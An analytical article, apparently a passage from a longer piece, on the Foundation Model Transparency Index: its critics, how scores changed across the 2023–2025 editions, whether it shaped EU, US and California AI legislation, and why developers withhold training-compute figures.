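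Critics also worried about transparency-washing, in which companies publish information to look responsible and deflect scrutiny without changing their practices. They argued that the researchers had given companies a guide to doing this by pointing out that each of 82 indicators had already been met by at least one company.

Bommasani and colleagues had anticipated both problems in the original paper. They warned that a company could gain points by stating that it withheld certain information and justifying the decision, or by adding minor details on easy indicators, and that companies could use transparency to resist stricter regulation. They advised readers to consider the index alongside other measures of company conduct. The critics found these caveats inadequate because the researchers still published a single score for each company.

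A single score does encourage this behavior, but it also attracts attention that a table of 1,000 separate judgments would not. The index published every score with its justification, so outsiders could detect empty disclosures and the critics could challenge the BLOOMZ scores in detail. Lambert, who expressed respect for the researchers' work, wrote that Longpre had privately acknowledged flaws in the method, but that the team had preferred to do something about transparency anyway.

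In the 2025 journal version, Bommasani and colleagues accepted part of the pay-to-win objection by adding a warning about companies with large legal and documentation teams. They also urged readers not to focus too heavily on the results to the detriment of particular companies. They did not change the scores, including BLOOMZ's 53 points.

Bommasani and colleagues reported that, among the six companies scored in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to first and second. These changes do not fit a simple version of the prediction, in which the largest companies use their greater resources to get the best scores. However, a smaller company can also raise its score by writing more documents without changing how it works.

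## What later editions and legislation show about its influence

There is good evidence that the index led some companies to publish new information, though some of that information later disappeared. The evidence that it shaped legislation is much weaker and comes largely from what the researchers themselves have written.

The team published further editions in May 2024 and December 2025, and the second of these appears to be the latest. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a November 2026 paper on what different groups need to know about generative AI, still cited the fall in scores from 2024 to 2025 as the index's finding.

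| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Who gathered the information | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | Companies for seven, researchers for six | 41 |

### The rise in May 2024

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 indicators and the standard for earning a point, but asked developers to report on each indicator themselves. Of the 19 developers contacted, 14 supplied transparency reports. The mean score rose by 21 points to 58. The top score was 85, for StarCoder, a model from a research collaboration backed by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The eight developers scored in both editions all improved, by an average of 19 points.

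The new method makes this rise hard to interpret. In 2023, the researchers searched public pages and could miss information. In 2024, employees who knew their company's documents pointed to the relevant passages, stated what they had thought too obvious to mention, and could add facts the company had never published. A higher score could therefore mean that a company had become more open or only that it had reported its existing disclosures better.

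The researchers marked information that was not public when the 2024 process began, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the 21-point rise in the average score came from new disclosures. Developers gave new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, so new disclosures account for roughly two-thirds of the rise. The rest came from some mixture of better reporting, newer models and a different set of companies.

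Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of energy. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. Other gains in score required less disclosure. The average for data labor rose from 17 to 50 percent, but three developers scored well because they said they had used no outside data workers. The average among the other 11 was 36 percent.

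Three developers chose the same model as in 2023, so a switch to a better-documented model cannot explain their gains. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained six for Llama 2 and OpenAI gained one for GPT-4. AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a company disclosing more because of the index, since about half of its 75 points came from newly disclosed information. OpenAI's one new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

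It is less clear that the poor scores of 2023 shamed companies into improving. If they had, the companies scored in 2023 should have done noticeably better in 2024 than the six scored for the first time. But the newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the returning companies. Being asked 100 direct questions may have mattered more than having been ranked before. This comparison is weak because the newcomers could study the 2023 results, and several released their models' weights, which tends to go with higher scores.

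Some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted to understand how transparent the developers' products were. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the index "likely contributes" to the improvements alongside other pressures, which is a fair reading of their evidence.

The 2024 mean also covers only companies that agreed to take part. Cohere and Inflection, which both scored below average in 2023, declined. Leaving them out of the 2023 results would raise that year's mean from 37 to 39. Developers chose their own flagship models in 2024, and the researchers acknowledged that a company could pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one.

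### The fall in December 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, reported a mean score of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The lowest score was 14, shared by xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Only seven of the 23 companies that the team contacted (30 percent) agreed to write reports, compared with 74 percent in 2024.

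Six of the ten companies from the first edition have appeared in all three:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mean of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The 2025 paper gives different scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) in one passage, but the figures in the table are the ones that reproduce the paper's overall mean. Of the other four original companies, Cohere declined to take part in 2025 and Stability AI did not reply. The team did not score Hugging Face or Inflection.

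The researchers had made many indicators stricter by 2025. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". Now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. To earn a point for reproducible tests, it had to publish the code and prompts. Other changes made points easier to earn. Many questions about data now covered only the five largest sources, and a company that lacked a figure could often earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that had it.

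The researchers also changed how they gathered information. They prepared reports for six companies that had not written their own (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) by searching public documents, as in 2023, and by running an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. Much of this information may not have changed a score, but the human searchers' omissions suggest that some of the 2023 scores were too low, as BLOOMZ's defenders had complained.

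Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to facts that no search could have found, such as a company's internal organization chart. But the companies that did not write reports may also have been more secretive to begin with. On six indicators that covered things that are public by nature, such as downloadable weights or a change log, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the companies that wrote reports.

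### Why the three means do not form a trend

The mean score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. The five companies scored only in 2024 averaged about 63, while the four scored only in 2025 averaged 21.5.

The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell only from 56 to 54, even though many of the indicators had become stricter. Individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The pattern is better described as a growing gap between companies than as an industry-wide increase in secrecy.

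The 2025 mean is also not comparable with the 2023 mean, although the two look similar. Only nine indicators were unchanged, so the scores cannot establish Wan and colleagues' claim that the progress of 2024 had been reversed, back to 2023 levels. Discussing provisional scores with the researchers also raised companies' scores by an average of 9.7 points in 2025, compared with 1.25 in 2023, when companies could cite only information that was already public.

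Comparing individual disclosures avoids some of these problems, and it shows that some companies stopped disclosing kinds of information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and then stopped naming one. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published one for Llama 2.

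Outside researchers found a similar pattern using a fixed set of questions. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 indicators from the 2025 index to 41 models or groups of models with downloadable weights, covering only pretraining, the main stage of training. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, scores fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Meta's Llama models went from 10 points to 6 and then to 8. An AI model did the first round of scoring and both authors checked it. The results do not cover closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series.

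Some evidence also suggests that the 2025 edition led companies to disclose new information. Sixteen companies had promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights from theft, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues said that some had done so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures alone do not prove that the index had this effect.

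### The claim that the index shaped legislation

Wan and colleagues wrote that the 2023 index "was incorporated into" two major policy efforts: the transparency requirements for general-purpose AI models in the European Union's AI Act, and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. They cited no draft, official record or statement by a lawmaker to support this. The 2024 edition had been more cautious, describing the two texts only as major steps that would make a number of disclosures mandatory.

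The timing suggests that the index did not play a large role in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The provision closest to the index's data indicators requires a public summary of training data. The European Parliament had backed a similar requirement in June 2023, four months before the index appeared, when it adopted a negotiating position that would have made developers of foundation models publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

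The Act also requires developers to document a model's architecture, the computation used to train it and its energy consumption, all of which were indicators in the 2023 index. Regulators can request this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers. The EU law's requirements are therefore similar to the index's indicators, but there is no documented use of the index.

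EU law has also influenced the index. The researchers aligned their 2025 indicators with the EU's template for training data summaries, so similarities between the two are not evidence that the index shaped the law. The EU AI Act's duties for foundation model developers took effect on August 2, 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. Wan and colleagues expected the required summaries to raise scores in future editions.

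The timing fits better for the US bill, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in December 2023, two months after the index. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for disclosing a model's training data, how the developer trained it and whether the developer collects data from users. The index had indicators on all of these topics. It is plausible that the index influenced the bill, but these were already common demands, so here too the similar content does not establish influence. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

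California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Wan and colleagues listed it among new regulations but did not claim that the index had shaped it. The law requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and it protects whistleblowers. No indicator in the 2023 index covered either. The index's team added indicators on risk thresholds and whistleblower policies in 2025, and said that protections in existing regulation were one reason for the whistleblower indicator. The law and the original index are both meant to increase transparency, but their specific requirements have little in common.

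### Influence through the researchers

The researchers' policy work is better documented than any use of the index. Bommasani was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group convened by the governor published in June 2025. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the index's advisory board, serves on a committee that advises the White House on AI, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

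These roles gave people connected with the index a direct way to bring its ideas into policy, but they also make it harder to separate the index's influence from theirs. If a passage in the code resembles an indicator, Bommasani may have argued for the same thing in both places. Likewise, a reference to the index in the California report would partly be an author citing their own earlier work. The evidence would be stronger if officials with no connection to the project said they had used the index to decide what to require.

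The code has had little measurable effect on disclosure so far. It encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation they prepare for regulators, but does not require them to. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had signed it in full, and xAI had signed part of it. These eight scored 11 points higher on average than the other five, but without IBM the gap shrinks to four. Wan and colleagues thought the code had come too late to affect how much companies disclosed in that edition.

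### What developers disclose about training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. No company earned the point for disclosing it in 2023. Six companies gave new information about it in 2024, and the average score for all computing indicators rose from 17 to 51 percent. But in 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their models' final training runs. AI21 Labs gave a figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

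Google said in its 2025 report that publishing these figures alongside a model's size and a summary of its data could reveal the company's methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Anthropic gave a less specific reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary.

By December 2026, the leading developers were still withholding their models' training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, examined a timeline of the leading models and found none for which the company had reported this figure. Almost all of those from the past year lacked even an outside estimate. Researchers' estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, according to Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, a longer article written with Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina.

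Developers that release their models' weights rarely do much better. Only two of the 41 entries that Islam and Zaman examined met the full standard for training compute. Some of the others included partial information, such as the number of hours the chips had run, but not enough detail about the method or the stage of training.

Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of AI's recent progress comes from more computing power and how much from better methods. Bachler argued that this matters for forecasting, because chip factories and power plants take years to build, while better methods face fewer physical limits. Ritchie pointed out that companies already have to calculate their training compute for regulators, so they could publish it immediately.
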